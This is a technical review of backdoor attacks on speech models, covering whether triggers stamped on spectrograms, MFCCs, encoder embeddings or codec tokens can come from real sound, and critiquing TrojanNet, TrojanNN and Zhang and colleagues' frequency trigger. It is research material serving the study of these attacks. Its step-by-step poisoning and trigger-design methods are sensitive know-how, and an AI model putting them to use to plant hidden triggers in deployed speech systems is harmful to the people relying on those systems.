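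The logarithm also needs a floor, since the log of zero is undefined. If the front end raises every energy below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value, no log energy can fall below −23.03. Many systems then normalise by subtracting each coefficient's mean over the recording, so every row of an array computed from a real sound must average zero. Some also divide by the standard deviation. With 98 frames, the largest value any coefficient can then take is √97, or 9.85, and only when the other 97 frames are all equal. No sound can therefore produce a stamp with a value of 15 on such features.

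### A reachable and an unreachable pattern

Turning up the volume by 12 dB adds 17.5 to the lowest coefficient, c₀, in all 98 frames and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, as long as no energy is at the floor and the louder recording does not clip. With an orthonormal cosine transform, c₀ is the sum of the 40 log energies divided by √40. The gain multiplies every energy by 15.85, which adds 2.76 to every log energy and 2.76 × √40 = 17.5 to c₀. It also multiplies the samples by four, so a recording that already peaks above a quarter of full scale will clip. One of the effect chains that Koffas and colleagues used as triggers starts with a gain of this size, followed by a filter and a phaser. If the system subtracts the mean, the gain alone does not change the features.

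No sound can produce this pattern of a single loud frame in silence: all 13 MFCCs are zero in frame m, while in frames m−1 and m+1, c₀ is −145.6 and the other twelve are zero. The value −145.6 is −23.03 × √40, the lowest that c₀ can take, so all 40 mel energies in both neighbours must be at the floor, and the 27 discarded coefficients cannot change that. Frame m needs a total mel energy of at least 40, which is 100 dB more than either neighbour has. The overlap between frames limits this difference to about 20 dB. Energy close to 8 kHz, which the filters mostly miss because the top one fades out there, could raise the limit to roughly 35 dB.

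### Searching for the waveform

The usual inversion runs the front end backwards. *Speech waveform synthesis from MFCC sequences with generative adversarial networks* (2018) writes the MFCCs as C = D log(M S), where S is the magnitude spectrogram, M the mel filterbank and D the shortened cosine transform. The approximate inverse is

Ŝ = M⁺ exp(D⁺ C)

where M⁺ and D⁺ are pseudo-inverses, which give the least-squares answer when no exact inverse exists. D⁺ fills the missing coefficients with zeros. M⁺ can give negative magnitudes, which the method raises to zero. The method needs negative values whenever the target breaks the overlap limit, as with energy in band two alone, because only a negative value at another frequency could cancel the spill into bands one and three.

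Ŝ has no phases, but Griffin–Lim can estimate them. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) recovers mel or MFCC features from the training updates that users share, then rebuilds the speech this way.

Inversion in stages can fail even when a suitable sound exists. In each frame, the 40 mel values leave 161 dimensions of possible spectra, and M⁺ picks one without using the neighbouring frames. That spectrum may be inconsistent with them even when another with the same mel values would be consistent. *MFCCGAN* (2023) compares keeping 40 MFCCs out of 128 mel bands to saving a JPEG at 30% quality. That loss is a serious problem for recovering the original recording, but an attacker needs only some sound with the right features.

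Gradient descent searches for that sound directly. The attacker starts from a waveform x, computes its features φ(x), measures the squared distance to the target c, and moves the samples slightly in the direction that reduces it, repeating until the distance stops falling. *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017) builds a front end for this purpose from differentiable steps: framing, a Hamming window, a Fourier transform written as a matrix product, a filterbank and a logarithm. The magnitude has no gradient at zero, so the method replaces it with √(0.001 + re² + im²), where re and im are the real and imaginary parts. The best results came from using gradient descent to find a spectrogram, Griffin–Lim to turn it into a waveform, and further gradient descent to refine the samples.

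A hard log floor can stall the search, because energies below the floor have zero gradient and so give no direction for changing the samples. A search that starts from digital silence will not move at all, which is one reason to start from a real recording.

When the search stops, the sound has features c + η, where η is both the leftover error and the side-effect features described earlier. If η is zero, the waveform proves that a sound can produce the target. If not, the result is as ambiguous as a failed Griffin–Lim reconstruction, because either no sound produces the target or the search missed one. Calculating the smallest possible error sometimes resolves this. For a stamp that puts band two 10 dB above two equal neighbours, the overlap limit means that even a perfect search leaves an error of about 3.2 dB, measured as the square root of the summed squares over the three bands. An error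 near that size shows that the search came close to the best possible result, and a much larger one shows that it did not.

The same search can also be checked on features from an unmodified recording, since a sound certainly exists for those. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) used five-second music clips of 110,250 samples and mel spectrograms of 64 bands by 431 frames, or 27,584 values. That is about four samples per mel value, much like the speech front end above. Even so, audio that Griffin–Lim rebuilt from unmodified mel spectrograms was so noisy that they left mel features out of their tests on reconstructed audio. The noise came from the estimated phases, so it doesn't show whether a sound exists for those features. Noisy audio can also have the right features, since many sounds share the same mel values and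 some of them sound bad.

### The outputs of a learned encoder

Learned encoders produce more numbers than the waveform has samples. WavLM produces one vector for every 20 ms of 16 kHz audio (*Rethinking Language Model-Based Generative Speech Enhancement in the Latent Space*, 2026). The base model's vectors have 768 numbers each, so one second of audio gives 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers from 16,000 samples. As with STFT magnitudes, an array that an attacker chose at random almost certainly could not come from any sound.

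Whisper loses dimensions earlier, in its log-mel stage. A 30-second window becomes 3,000 frames of 80 bands, or 240,000 numbers. The medium model's encoder expands these into 1,500 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 1.5 million. The embeddings that real audio can produce therefore form a set with at most 16% as many dimensions as the encoder's output space.

Attention and, in many designs, normalisation restrict the network's outputs further. Attention layers let every vector depend on the whole recording, so an attacker cannot set one vector and leave the others alone. With MFCCs, an attacker can set frames a few steps apart almost independently. Many designs also end each layer with a normalisation that fixes the mean and spread of the vector's numbers, then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the output on a fixed curved surface, whatever the audio.

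These arguments cover only exact matches, not how far an arbitrary vector is from the nearest real output. That distance matters because the downstream model may respond just as strongly to a close match. Gradient descent can measure it, because the encoder is differentiable too. The original aim of *On Using Backpropagation* was to find waveforms that produce a chosen pattern of activity inside a neural network.

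### What a vocoder guarantees

An attacker can write the trigger into the features and run a vocoder, a model that turns features into audio. The vocoder will produce a waveform from any array it receives, but the encoder may not turn that waveform back into the same array.

Recent work shows that speech can be rebuilt from learned features. *OLIVE* (2026) trained a separate vocoder on the frozen features of each of several encoders, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. It used features from the early, local part of each encoder because these keep the most acoustic detail. *WavCube* (2026) adapts features from the last layer of WavLM-Large and rebuilds 16 kHz speech from them with a 317-million-parameter decoder. The decoder predicts STFT coefficients and then applies an inverse STFT, which removes any inconsistent part of them.

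*WavCube* compares the rebuilt speech with the original for intelligibility, wording, perceived quality and speaker identity. A backdoor attacker instead needs to measure the distance between the features put into the vocoder and the features that the encoder extracts from the vocoder's output. A decoder can score well on every speech measure and still produce clean speech without the trigger, particularly if its training data contained nothing like the trigger.

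### Token sequences

Some systems replace each vector with a discrete token. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) describes the usual method for HuBERT-type features, which gives each frame the number of its nearest k-means cluster centre. To produce a given token, a sound only has to put the vector somewhere in the region around that token's centre, not at an exact point. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) notes that the token changes only when the vector crosses the boundary of its region.

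For token sequences, counting dimensions no longer rules anything out. With 500 clusters and 50 tokens per second, there are about 2⁴⁴⁸ possible one-second sequences, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ recordings that 16,000 samples of 16 bits can form. A real sound can normally produce any single token, because the clusters come from real audio and each one normally contains real frames. But neighbouring vectors depend on the same audio, so some tokens may never follow one another in any recording.

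*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* makes small changes to the waveform so that an encoder's continuous output drifts, which can move vectors across quantisation boundaries and change the tokens. The optimisation compares the altered audio only with the original and has no target token sequence, so it tests whether an attacker can disturb the tokens but not whether an attacker can choose them.

A neural codec is an encoder and decoder trained together to compress audio into tokens. To test whether a sound can produce a chosen token sequence, one can decode the sequence to audio with the codec's own decoder, encode the audio again and compare the tokens. *LILAC* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a codec idempotent if every valid sequence passes this test. In its tests on 100 speech clips, the share of tokens unchanged after one pass was 80.5% for EnCodec, 32.9% for Mimi, 10.9% for FocalCodec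 and 1.7% for DAC. In a broader test of 12 codecs, every one changed at least 15% of its tokens.

All of these sequences came from real recordings, so a sound that produces each of them exists. Yet when DAC decoded them and encoded the resulting audio, almost all the tokens changed. Failing this decode-and-encode test is therefore very weak evidence that no sound can produce a sequence, but passing it is proof that one can, because the decoded audio is such a sound.

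Yi and colleagues designed LILAC so that every valid sequence passes:

1. The encoder applies an invertible transform to the waveform. For every 2,560 samples it keeps 20 of the resulting numbers and discards the rest.
2. It rounds each kept number to one of 16 levels, which gives the tokens.
3. The decoder predicts the discarded numbers and inverts the transform to get audio.
4. Encoding that audio recovers the same kept numbers, together with the predictions, which the encoder discards. Rounding numbers that are already rounded changes nothing.

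The argument holds for any weights and any predictions. All 7,457 test clips also came back with identical tokens. Since every combination of levels is valid, any sequence an attacker writes for LILAC has a waveform, however strange it sounds. This shows only that the waveform exists, because the proof treats samples as real numbers of any size and does not cover clipping, 16-bit rounding or the effects of a room.

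O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Code Drift*, found that versions of the same codec can differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated encoding. On a perceptual quality score with a maximum of about 4.6, the 44.1 kHz version of DAC fell from 3.97 after one encoding of the VCTK speech recordings to 3.17 after 25. The 24 kHz version fell from 4.30 to 1.28. In the most stable codecs, repeated encoding led towards token sequences that barely changed with further passes. An attacker could use such a sequence, since audio demonstrably produces it, but the codec determines which sequence the process reaches.

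O'Reilly and colleagues shifted recordings by up to 2 ms and counted the tokens that stayed the same. The codecs that best withstood repeated encoding tended to be the ones whose tokens changed most under these shifts. An attacker does not control where the frames begin in a room, so a token trigger that survives a file conversion could still fail when played aloud.

Researchers who watermark generated speech face nearly the same problem. They bias a model's choice of tokens and must detect that bias after the audio has passed through the encoder. *MARC* (2026) reviews several methods that reduce the mismatch by grouping tokens. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) treats the errors as random moves between tokens and groups tokens that tend to replace each other. An attacker could define a trigger over such groups in the same way, but the pattern would be less specific. Token sequences generated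 by a model may also survive this process differently from sequences taken from recordings. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports such a difference for Mimi, and a trigger written directly as tokens is more like a generated sequence than a recorded one.

### An embedding as trigger and as target

An encoder's range limits an attacker only when the embedding is the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a downstream classifier to answer "yes" whenever a certain vector appears among WavLM's outputs, and leaves WavLM unchanged. To activate the backdoor with sound, the attacker must find audio that makes the original WavLM produce that vector or something close to it. The safest choice is to take the vector from real audio, for example by encoding speech with a bell in the background. *Pmeta-TLA* changes the timbre in feature space and converts the result to audio, so its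 trigger is in waveform space.

When an attacker targets the embedding, they retrain the encoder to move its range towards the target. Yun and colleagues chose a vector of ones. During training, they added a penalty for the cosine distance between that vector and the output of HuBERT's fourth transformer layer whenever a siren was present. The original HuBERT therefore did not have to produce this vector for any sound. Cosine distance compares only directions, so the output did not have to match the vector's length either. Replacing the ones with another fixed vector made little difference.

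## Digital experiments that write the trigger into the features

In a digital test, the model receives the triggered input as data, so an attacker or researcher can edit the front end's output without making a sound. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) did this to spectrum images of spoken digits in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack, TrojanNet, is easy to confuse with TrojanNN, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Later papers describe TrojanNN's speech trigger in conflicting ways. Two other studies put patches on mel spectrograms. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* uses a patch as a baseline to compare with its own method, and Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, put one on spectrograms of passing vehicles.

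| Attack | Model and data | Stamp | Data carrying the trigger | Clean accuracy after the attack | Attack success rate | Audio made from the stamped input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNet, Tang and colleagues | Small convolutional network, ten spoken digits, 5,000 training images of 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 binary patch | None | No figure for speech | No figure for speech | No |
| TrojanNN, Liu and colleagues | 19-layer network, spoken numbers | 10% of the spectrogram | Half of a synthetic retraining set | 96–97%, from about 99% | 96.3–100% | Yes |
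| Patch baseline, *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* | Four keyword networks, Speech Commands | Small pixel pattern | 300–500 clips | Changes by 2.0–2.8 points | 94.6–97.1% | Method not stated |
| Same baseline | Three emotion networks, two datasets | Small pixel pattern | 450–550 clips | Changes by 3.1–4.2 points | 91.1–94.2% | Method not stated |
| Vehicle patch, Dahme | Small convolutional network, six vehicle classes | 12 × 12 white patch | 48 clips (0.5%) | 87.44%, from 87.6% | 94.87% with the patch and without it | No |

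### TrojanNet reads sixteen pixels

TrojanNet needs no poisoned data. Tang and colleagues leave the target model's weights alone and connect a second network to the same input. A mask selects one fixed 4 × 4 region, and its sixteen values feed this module, which has four layers of eight neurons. Each trigger is a pattern of eleven ones and five zeros that looks like a fragment of a QR code. There are 4,368 such patterns, and the attacker assigns a different one to each label they want to control. During training, the module learns to identify each pattern and to output zeros for anything else, including random patches of photographs.

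A merge layer then combines the two outputs. With the settings in the paper, it computes

y = softmax((0.7 · y_module + 0.3 · y_model) / 0.1)

The module contributes zeros when there is no patch, so the model's top label doesn't change. When a patch is present, the module can override even a label the model gives 100% confidence once the module's confidence in the target label exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

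The paper gives little evidence that the attack works on speech. It reports 100% attack success on four image datasets and claims effectiveness on five applications, but its table of attack results omits speech. For speech it shows a spectrum image of "0" with the patch, next to a clean image of "9", and reports one measurement, a false-alarm test in which the module did not respond to 99.95% of ordinary patches cut from the spectrum images. The attack would very probably work on stamped images, because the module recognised all 4,368 patterns when tested alone and takes no input from the rest of the spectrogram. This assumes that the stamp overwrites the sixteen cells. The paper writes the step as x ← x + r, and if the attacker adds the pattern r, the speech underneath remains and alters the values.

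Tang and colleagues describe no step that turns the patched image into sound, and there may be no sound that produces a hard-edged binary patch. The module also learns to reject random patches and binary patterns outside its list, and a patch blurred by overlapping frames could look more like these than like the original. The paper does not measure how much blur the module tolerates.

The attack also depends on the trigger's position, and in tests on face images it worked well only near the preset location. Horizontal position on a spectrogram is time, so a sound with exactly the right pattern would still have to start at the right moment. Tang and colleagues widened the working area by adding a network that finds the patch and passes it to the module, but they tested this only on faces.

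### Where TrojanNN's noise enters

Chen and colleagues say that TrojanNN injects background noise into the waveform. The paper itself describes a longer route:

1. The attacker picks a region of the model's input, which for speech is a spectrogram, and a well-connected neuron inside the network.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the values in that region until the neuron responds strongly. The result is the trigger.
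3. The attacker has no training data, so gradient descent also builds a synthetic input for each label.
4. The attacker retrains the later layers on two copies of each synthetic input, one with the trigger and the target label and one without the trigger and with its own label.

For speech, Liu and colleagues worried that editing a spectrogram directly could change the spoken content, so they converted the spectrograms to audio, stamped the trigger on the audio and converted the result back to spectrograms for the model. They call this "a lossy process" that adds random noise. They do not explain how they turned a pattern found on a spectrogram into something that can be mixed into audio.

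Liu and colleagues searched for TrojanNN's speech trigger on a spectrogram but inserted it in audio, which makes it a waveform-space trigger. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) shows two spectrograms from the dataset, and the trigger appears as white noise at the start of the recording. Some of the confusion comes from the TrojanNN code repository, which supplies the speech triggers as PNG images and has a test script that takes a spectrogram image as input. Anyone who looked only at the repository would conclude that the trigger is a patch on a picture.

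The attack's results depend on the length of the noise. When the noise took up 5% of the recording, the attack succeeded on 82.8% of the original data and clean accuracy fell by 7 points. At 15%, success reached 100% and clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. At 10%, the paper reports a success rate of 100% in its overview but 96.3% in its study of trigger sizes. The overview also lists an accuracy of 96%, which the text describes as the model's accuracy before the attack, although the paper's other results put that accuracy at about 99%.

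TrojanNN offers little support for the idea that drawn patches work as sounds, because its trigger was a burst of noise, one of the easiest patterns to produce with a real sound. The trigger was also converted to audio and back before it reached the model.

### Patches on mel spectrograms

*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* lists "some time-frequency mask of the spectrogram" among earlier speech triggers, but it cites seven works together without indicating which one used a mask. Such summaries are unreliable evidence of where a trigger was inserted, as the accounts of TrojanNN show. *Pmeta-TLA* describes an attack called Trojan-Model as adding auditory perturbations "into the features", which could mean that the attack edits the feature array directly or uses a sound that changes it.

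The target is clearer in the baseline from *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, which adapts BadNets by putting a tiny pixel pattern on an 80-band mel spectrogram. Another trigger in the comparison is a short noise clip mixed into the signal, which works at any position. The pixel pattern beat the noise clip by 0.4 to 4.5 points in all eight pairings of keyword network and dataset, but lost in all six emotion pairings. Each figure is the highest success rate reached with the largest number of poisoned clips, so these are best cases.

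The study also rates the sound quality of 500 poisoned clips for every trigger, including the pixel pattern, so some audio must have existed. It converts the edited spectrograms for its own rhythm trigger to speech with a neural vocoder, but it does not say how the pixel pattern became audio. It also does not say whether the classifier read the stamped array or features extracted again from that audio, and only the second would show that the pattern survives as sound.

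The poisoning rate is also uncertain. The paper equates 500 poisoned clips with about 1% of the first version of Speech Commands and 0.5% of the second. Elsewhere it equates 50 clips with 0.22%, which would make 500 clips 2.2%. The percentages probably differ because one calculation uses the whole dataset and the other uses only the ten words the model learns.

Dahme's recent experiment is fully explicit about the stamp, but it does not demonstrate a backdoor. He trained a network on recordings from street intersections in Melbourne, relabelled 48 truck clips as "car" and put a bright white square in the corner of each of their log-mel spectrograms. The model then labelled 94.87% of test trucks with the square as cars, which alone would look like a successful trigger, but it labelled exactly the same share as cars without the square. Relabelling 48 trucks without adding any squares gave 95.7%.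 The truck class was small, and relabelling had removed about 26% of its examples, so the model mislabelled most trucks with or without the square.

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.16 points. Trucks make up 2.7% of the clips, so a model that went from recognising them to missing 95% of them should have lost about 2.6 points. The original model may have recognised few trucks in the first place, since a model that always answered "car" would score about 84%.

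Dahme stamps the patch onto the spectrogram and reports no audio made from the stamped version, but he calls the patch inaudible because it leaves almost no difference from the clean audio. The patch covers the top 12 of 128 mel bands, roughly 6 to 8 kHz, and 12 frames, which last 135 ms. If a sound did match this bright square, it would be a short burst of hiss well within the range of normal hearing.

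### Adding the trigger one step earlier

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences for machine learning, includes an example notebook called *Creating Audio Trigger Poison Samples with ART*. The notebook uses one-second clips of eight spoken commands. For both training and test clips, the code mixes a cough into the audio samples with `trigger.insert(x_audio)` before computing spectrograms. Each spectrogram has 124 frames and 129 frequencies, and the network shrinks it to 32 × 32 before the first convolution.

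Swapping those two operations and drawing a patch instead of mixing in a cough would make this a feature-space attack. In the current order, every poisoned spectrogram corresponds to a real sound, and the notebook plays some of the clips.

The notebook is a demonstration and a poor guide to how strong such attacks are. It poisons 1,600 of 6,400 training clips, or 25%. It measures attack success on 400 test clips without removing those that already contain the target word "stop", so a model with no backdoor would score roughly 12% if the words were equally common. It also does not measure the backdoored model's accuracy on clean clips.

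Studies of models that take MFCCs as input also add the trigger to the audio before extracting features. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026; conference version 2022), the attacker adds rain, a whistle or a bird call to the first samples of a recording. Koffas and colleagues did the same with their ultrasonic tone. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) adds clicks to the waveform during both training and testing and leaves physical recording to future work. Krčo and colleagues describe two recent attacks on speech models in which the attacker modifies the audio at the time of use. None of these attacks writes the trigger directly into an MFCC array, and Yun and colleagues use their fixed embedding only as a training target.

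### Four combinations of training and test

An attacker can insert the trigger into the features or the waveform during training, and again into either one at test time. In the table, φ(x) stands for the features of a clean recording x, δ for the pattern the attacker designed, and η for the unintended features that appear when a real sound carries the pattern.

| Insertion at training | Insertion at test | Features the model learns from | Features it receives at test |
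|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Features | φ(x) + δ | φ(x) + δ |
| Waveform | Waveform | φ(x) + δ + η | φ(x) + δ + η |
| Features | Waveform | φ(x) + δ | φ(x) + δ + η |
| Waveform | Features | φ(x) + δ + η | φ(x) + δ |

Dahme inserts the patch into the features in both training and testing, and the toolbox notebook inserts the cough into the waveform in both, so each model is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on.

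Poisoning waveforms in training and inserting features at test is rarely a problem for the attacker, who can mix the trigger into the audio on their own computer, run the front end and insert the resulting features, side effects included. This doesn't work when the attacker poisons features in training and plays a real sound at test, because they no longer control the feature array and the sound's side effects also appear in it. None of the three studies that stamp spectrograms reports an attack success rate for feature poisoning followed by a real sound.

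### Why a backdoor tolerates side effects

An evasion attack alters the input, producing an adversarial example, and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker calculates a change δ that would move the features φ(x) across the model's decision boundary. A real sound instead produces φ(x) + δ + η, where η is the deviation from the intended features, and this may not cross the boundary. Because the attack doesn't move the boundary, the attacker then has to search for another sound.

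In a backdoor attack, training moves the decision boundary. The poisoned examples already contain η, so the model learns to associate the whole pattern, including any unintended part, with the target label. The features don't have to match the attacker's design, as long as the front end outputs a distinctive pattern in training and outputs it again at test time.

In the three-sample example, the attacker draws a stamp with the values (0, 1), (0, 0), and the nearest real sound has the spectrogram (0.25, 0.75), (−0.25, −0.25). A model trained on the drawing must recognise this second array at test, even though it was not in the training data. Training on the second array instead removes the mismatch.

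For a simple detector, the size of the loss follows directly. Suppose the detector multiplies the complex spectrogram by fixed weights and adds up the results, and suppose that training on the drawing gives it weights proportional to δ, scaled to unit length. Its response to the drawing is ‖δ‖. A real sound carries only the projection P(δ), the part of the drawing that survives conversion to audio, and produces the response

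⟨δ, P(δ)⟩ / ‖δ‖ = ‖P(δ)‖² / ‖δ‖

The equality holds because P is an orthogonal projection. The response is therefore its training value multiplied by the fraction of the stamp's energy that survives the projection. This fraction is 75% for the stamp on silence and about 32% for a random pattern in the speech front end with a 512-point transform. Whether the backdoor still fires depends on the detector's threshold, which was set in training.

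If the attacker poisons with the sound instead, the weights align with P(δ), and the response is ‖P(δ)‖ in both training and testing. For the random pattern, this is only 56% of ‖δ‖, so the trigger is weaker than the attacker intended, but the model learns its threshold from that weaker trigger. Real networks are nonlinear and usually take magnitudes or mel values as input, so these percentages don't predict attack success rates, but the same mismatch between training and testing arises when the trigger is written into the features.

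With mel features, a stamp also differs from a real sound because it overwrites part of the array with the same values in every recording, while a sound's effect depends on the speech underneath it. If the energies add, a trigger as loud as the speech in some band raises the natural log energy there by 0.69, one 20 dB quieter raises it by 0.01, and one 20 dB louder raises it by 4.6. Poisoning with sound therefore trains the model on many of these effects instead of the single one a fixed patch provides.

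### When the same output does not recur

The same trigger waveform can produce different features in training and testing, because the features also depend on the trigger's volume, its timing and the exact settings of the front end. With a 400-sample Hann window, a click at the centre of a frame gives one strong column and two faint neighbours. If the click comes 80 samples (5 ms) later, it falls midway between two frame centres and gives two equal columns, each at 65% of the original peak. A model trained only on the first version may not respond to the second.

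Attackers deal with this by varying the trigger during training. Yun and colleagues insert the siren or bark at a random point in each recording. In one set of experiments, *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* randomly varies the click's level within 3 dB of the speech level. Room echoes and noise also alter the features, so Chen and colleagues expect triggers added to the training data as clean files to fail over the air. TrojanNet's module is trained without any variation in the trigger, since every copy of a pattern has the same sixteen values.

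## Converting spectrogram patterns to audio and back

A round-trip test measures how much side effects weaken a trigger. The researcher converts the modified spectrogram to audio, extracts the features again and gives them to the same model. Work on music classifiers has used a similar test, but without a backdoor.

### Attacked spectrograms rebuilt as music

Koerich and colleagues used GTZAN, which has 1,000 thirty-second clips in ten genres. They cut each clip into 21 overlapping five-second segments and trained two kinds of network, one on spectrograms and one on raw audio samples. The spectrograms were either STFT magnitudes (257 frequencies by 431 frames) or mel spectrograms with 64 bands. They assigned each clip the genre predicted for most of its segments.

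The attacks on the spectrogram network used two gradient methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every cell of the spectrogram up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this in smaller steps. Neither attack was designed to make the network predict a particular genre, so success means a drop in accuracy. Random guessing would score 10%.

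The team rebuilt audio from STFT magnitudes by combining them with the original recording's phases and applying the inverse STFT. The error in audio rebuilt from unmodified spectrograms was more than 90 dB below the music, and the waveform network classified this audio about as well as the originals (78.49% against 77.69%).

| Input | Spectrogram network, mel features | Spectrogram network, STFT magnitudes | Waveform network, audio rebuilt from STFT magnitudes |
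|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.87% | 75.84% | 78.49% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 19.32% | 17.35% | 28.00% |
| Attacked with BIM | 12.09% | 11.58% | 33.85% |

The attack clearly left something harmful in the audio. But the table doesn't show how much the conversion weakened the attack, because the last two columns come from different networks. Koerich and colleagues did not extract new spectrograms from the rebuilt audio and test them on the network they had attacked. Each five-second segment has 110,250 samples, while its complex spectrogram has 431 × 512 = 220,672 real numbers, so about half the energy of a patternless change would survive the conversion. Nobody measured how losing the other half affected the attack.

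Part of the drop on rebuilt audio may also come from ordinary noise. BIM was the stronger attack on the spectrogram network, but FGSM did more damage to the waveform network. FGSM's changes were also louder, at about 15 dB below the music compared with about 20 dB for BIM. A test with random noise at the same levels would have separated the effect of noise from the effect of the attacks, but the study does not report one. Four listeners heard a difference in every pair of clips, and most described it as slight background noise.

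The team left mel features out of this test because Griffin–Lim's output was too noisy. Even without an attack, its error was only 8.7 dB below the music. The attack's changes were about 43 dB below the music, so the conversion error was about 34 dB louder than the changes.

These inputs are adversarial examples, and the networks had no backdoor. The equivalent backdoor test would take one model trained on stamped spectrograms and measure three things: attack success on the stamped arrays, attack success on features extracted again from audio made from those arrays, and the share of unstamped recordings that receive the target label after the same conversion. The last measurement is necessary because conversion noise might activate the backdoor without a stamp. The three earlier studies of stamped spectrograms do not report attack success after conversion to audio and back.

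### A trigger drawn in the Fourier transform of a spectrogram

Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, avoid the mismatch by converting their pattern to audio before poisoning. They treat the spectrogram as an image and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of striped patterns. Each point in the transform stands for stripes of one spacing and angle. The attack has six steps:

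1. The attacker trains a clean model on similar data. Its architecture need not match the victim's.
2. The attacker adds one striped pattern at a time to the spectrograms and records how much the model's output changes. The results form a map of the model's sensitivity.
3. The attacker selects the most sensitive points, about 5% of the total, gives each a positive value and sets every other point to zero.
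4. The attacker sets all the phases to zero. A two-dimensional inverse transform turns the points into a spectrogram, and a second inverse transform turns the spectrogram into a waveform.
5. The attacker lowers the values until the waveform is inaudible.
6. The attacker adds the waveform to the speech samples, starting at a random point in each recording, and changes the labels.

The last step makes this a waveform-space trigger, despite the paper's title. The victim's front end computes features from the mixed audio in both training and testing.

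Zhang and colleagues also consider training outsourcing, in which the attacker trains the model for the victim and adjusts the trigger and the model together. The training objective rewards attack success and penalises distortion of the speech, energy at frequencies where hearing is sensitive, and outputs that depend on when the trigger starts.

### How much of the drawn pattern survives

The paper treats the drawn matrix and the two-dimensional transform of the trigger's own spectrogram as interchangeable. They match only if the drawn spectrogram is consistent, and the paper does not check this. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's example settings of 256-sample frames with a hop of 128. It assumes a Hann window and the least-squares inverse.

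With these settings, one second of audio at 16 kHz gives 124 frames, and its complex spectrogram contains 124 × 256 = 31,744 real numbers. These are computed from only 16,000 samples, so a pattern chosen without regard to consistency keeps about half its energy on average when converted to audio and back.

Individual striped patterns can do much better or worse than this. If the stripes run along the time axis, repeat p times between 0 and 8 kHz and have zero phase, the inverse transform of each frame contains only two clicks, one 2p samples after the start of the frame and the other 2p samples before its end. When p is small, both clicks lie near the edges of the frame, where the window has almost faded out. The same moment falls near the middle of a neighbouring frame, which is silent there and has far more weight in the average.

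| Stripes between 0 and 8 kHz | Position of the clicks in a 256-sample frame | Energy that survives conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Samples 16 and 240 | 0.2% |
| 16 | Samples 32 and 224 | 3% |
| 24 | Samples 48 and 208 | 17% |
| 40 | Samples 80 and 176 | 83% |
| 48 | Samples 96 and 160 | 97% |

Conversion therefore nearly erases broad stripes but keeps fine ones. The sensitivity map in step 2 does not account for this difference. Choosing phases that put the sound in the middle of each frame would avoid most of the loss.

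The front end changes the pattern in two more ways when it takes magnitudes. The drawn stripes alternate between positive and negative values, and taking magnitudes makes the negative values positive, so the dark half of each stripe becomes bright and eight stripes look like sixteen. The pattern is also distorted when the trigger is mixed with speech. Where the speech is much louder, the trigger changes a cell's magnitude by its own magnitude times the cosine of the phase difference between the two. Speech phases vary between recordings, so the same trigger brightens a cell in one recording and darkens it in another. The pattern appears cleanly only in cells where the recording is quieter than the trigger.

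The backdoor still works after the conversion because the model trains on whatever remains of the pattern. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises the pattern as drawn.

### Results on files and in rooms

Zhang and colleagues tested six models, three that recognize spoken keywords and three that recognize speakers, each on two datasets and with both kinds of attacker. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 98.22% in all 24 combinations, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.72 points. When the sensitivity maps came from a different model, the success rate was lower but still at least 93.09% for keywords and 82.19% for speakers.

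The over-the-air tests used one keyword network and took place in two offices and an apartment. In the first kind of test, the researchers mixed the trigger into 200 recordings and played them through a loudspeaker 1 to 2 metres from a microphone. In the second, three people spoke in one of the offices while a loudspeaker played the trigger. The table gives the range of attack success rates over rooms, speakers and distances. "Simulated rooms" means the attacker applied computed room echoes during poisoning or training.

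| Attacker and test | Without simulated rooms | With simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons data, trigger mixed into recordings | 41.0–49.5% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Poisons data, live speech | 35.0–41.0% | 65.5–72.0% |
| Trains the model, trigger mixed into recordings | 63.0–75.5% | 84.0–93.0% |
| Trains the model, live speech | 40.5–44.0% | 73.0–76.0% |

The abstract gives a success rate of more than 81.0% for physical attacks. The lowest result for recordings that already contained the trigger was slightly below that, at 80.5%, and every result for live speech was well below it. Only the live test matches a person talking to a device while an attacker plays the trigger nearby. With white noise added at 45 or 55 dB, success on live speech fell to between 63.0% and 69.5%, even with the more capable attacker.

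### Triggers reported far below the noise

The quietest trigger in the paper is 95.5 dB below ambient noise. It targets DeepSpeaker, a speaker-recognition network, in the setting where the attacker trains the model. With the VCTK speech recordings, it succeeded on 99.94% of test inputs.

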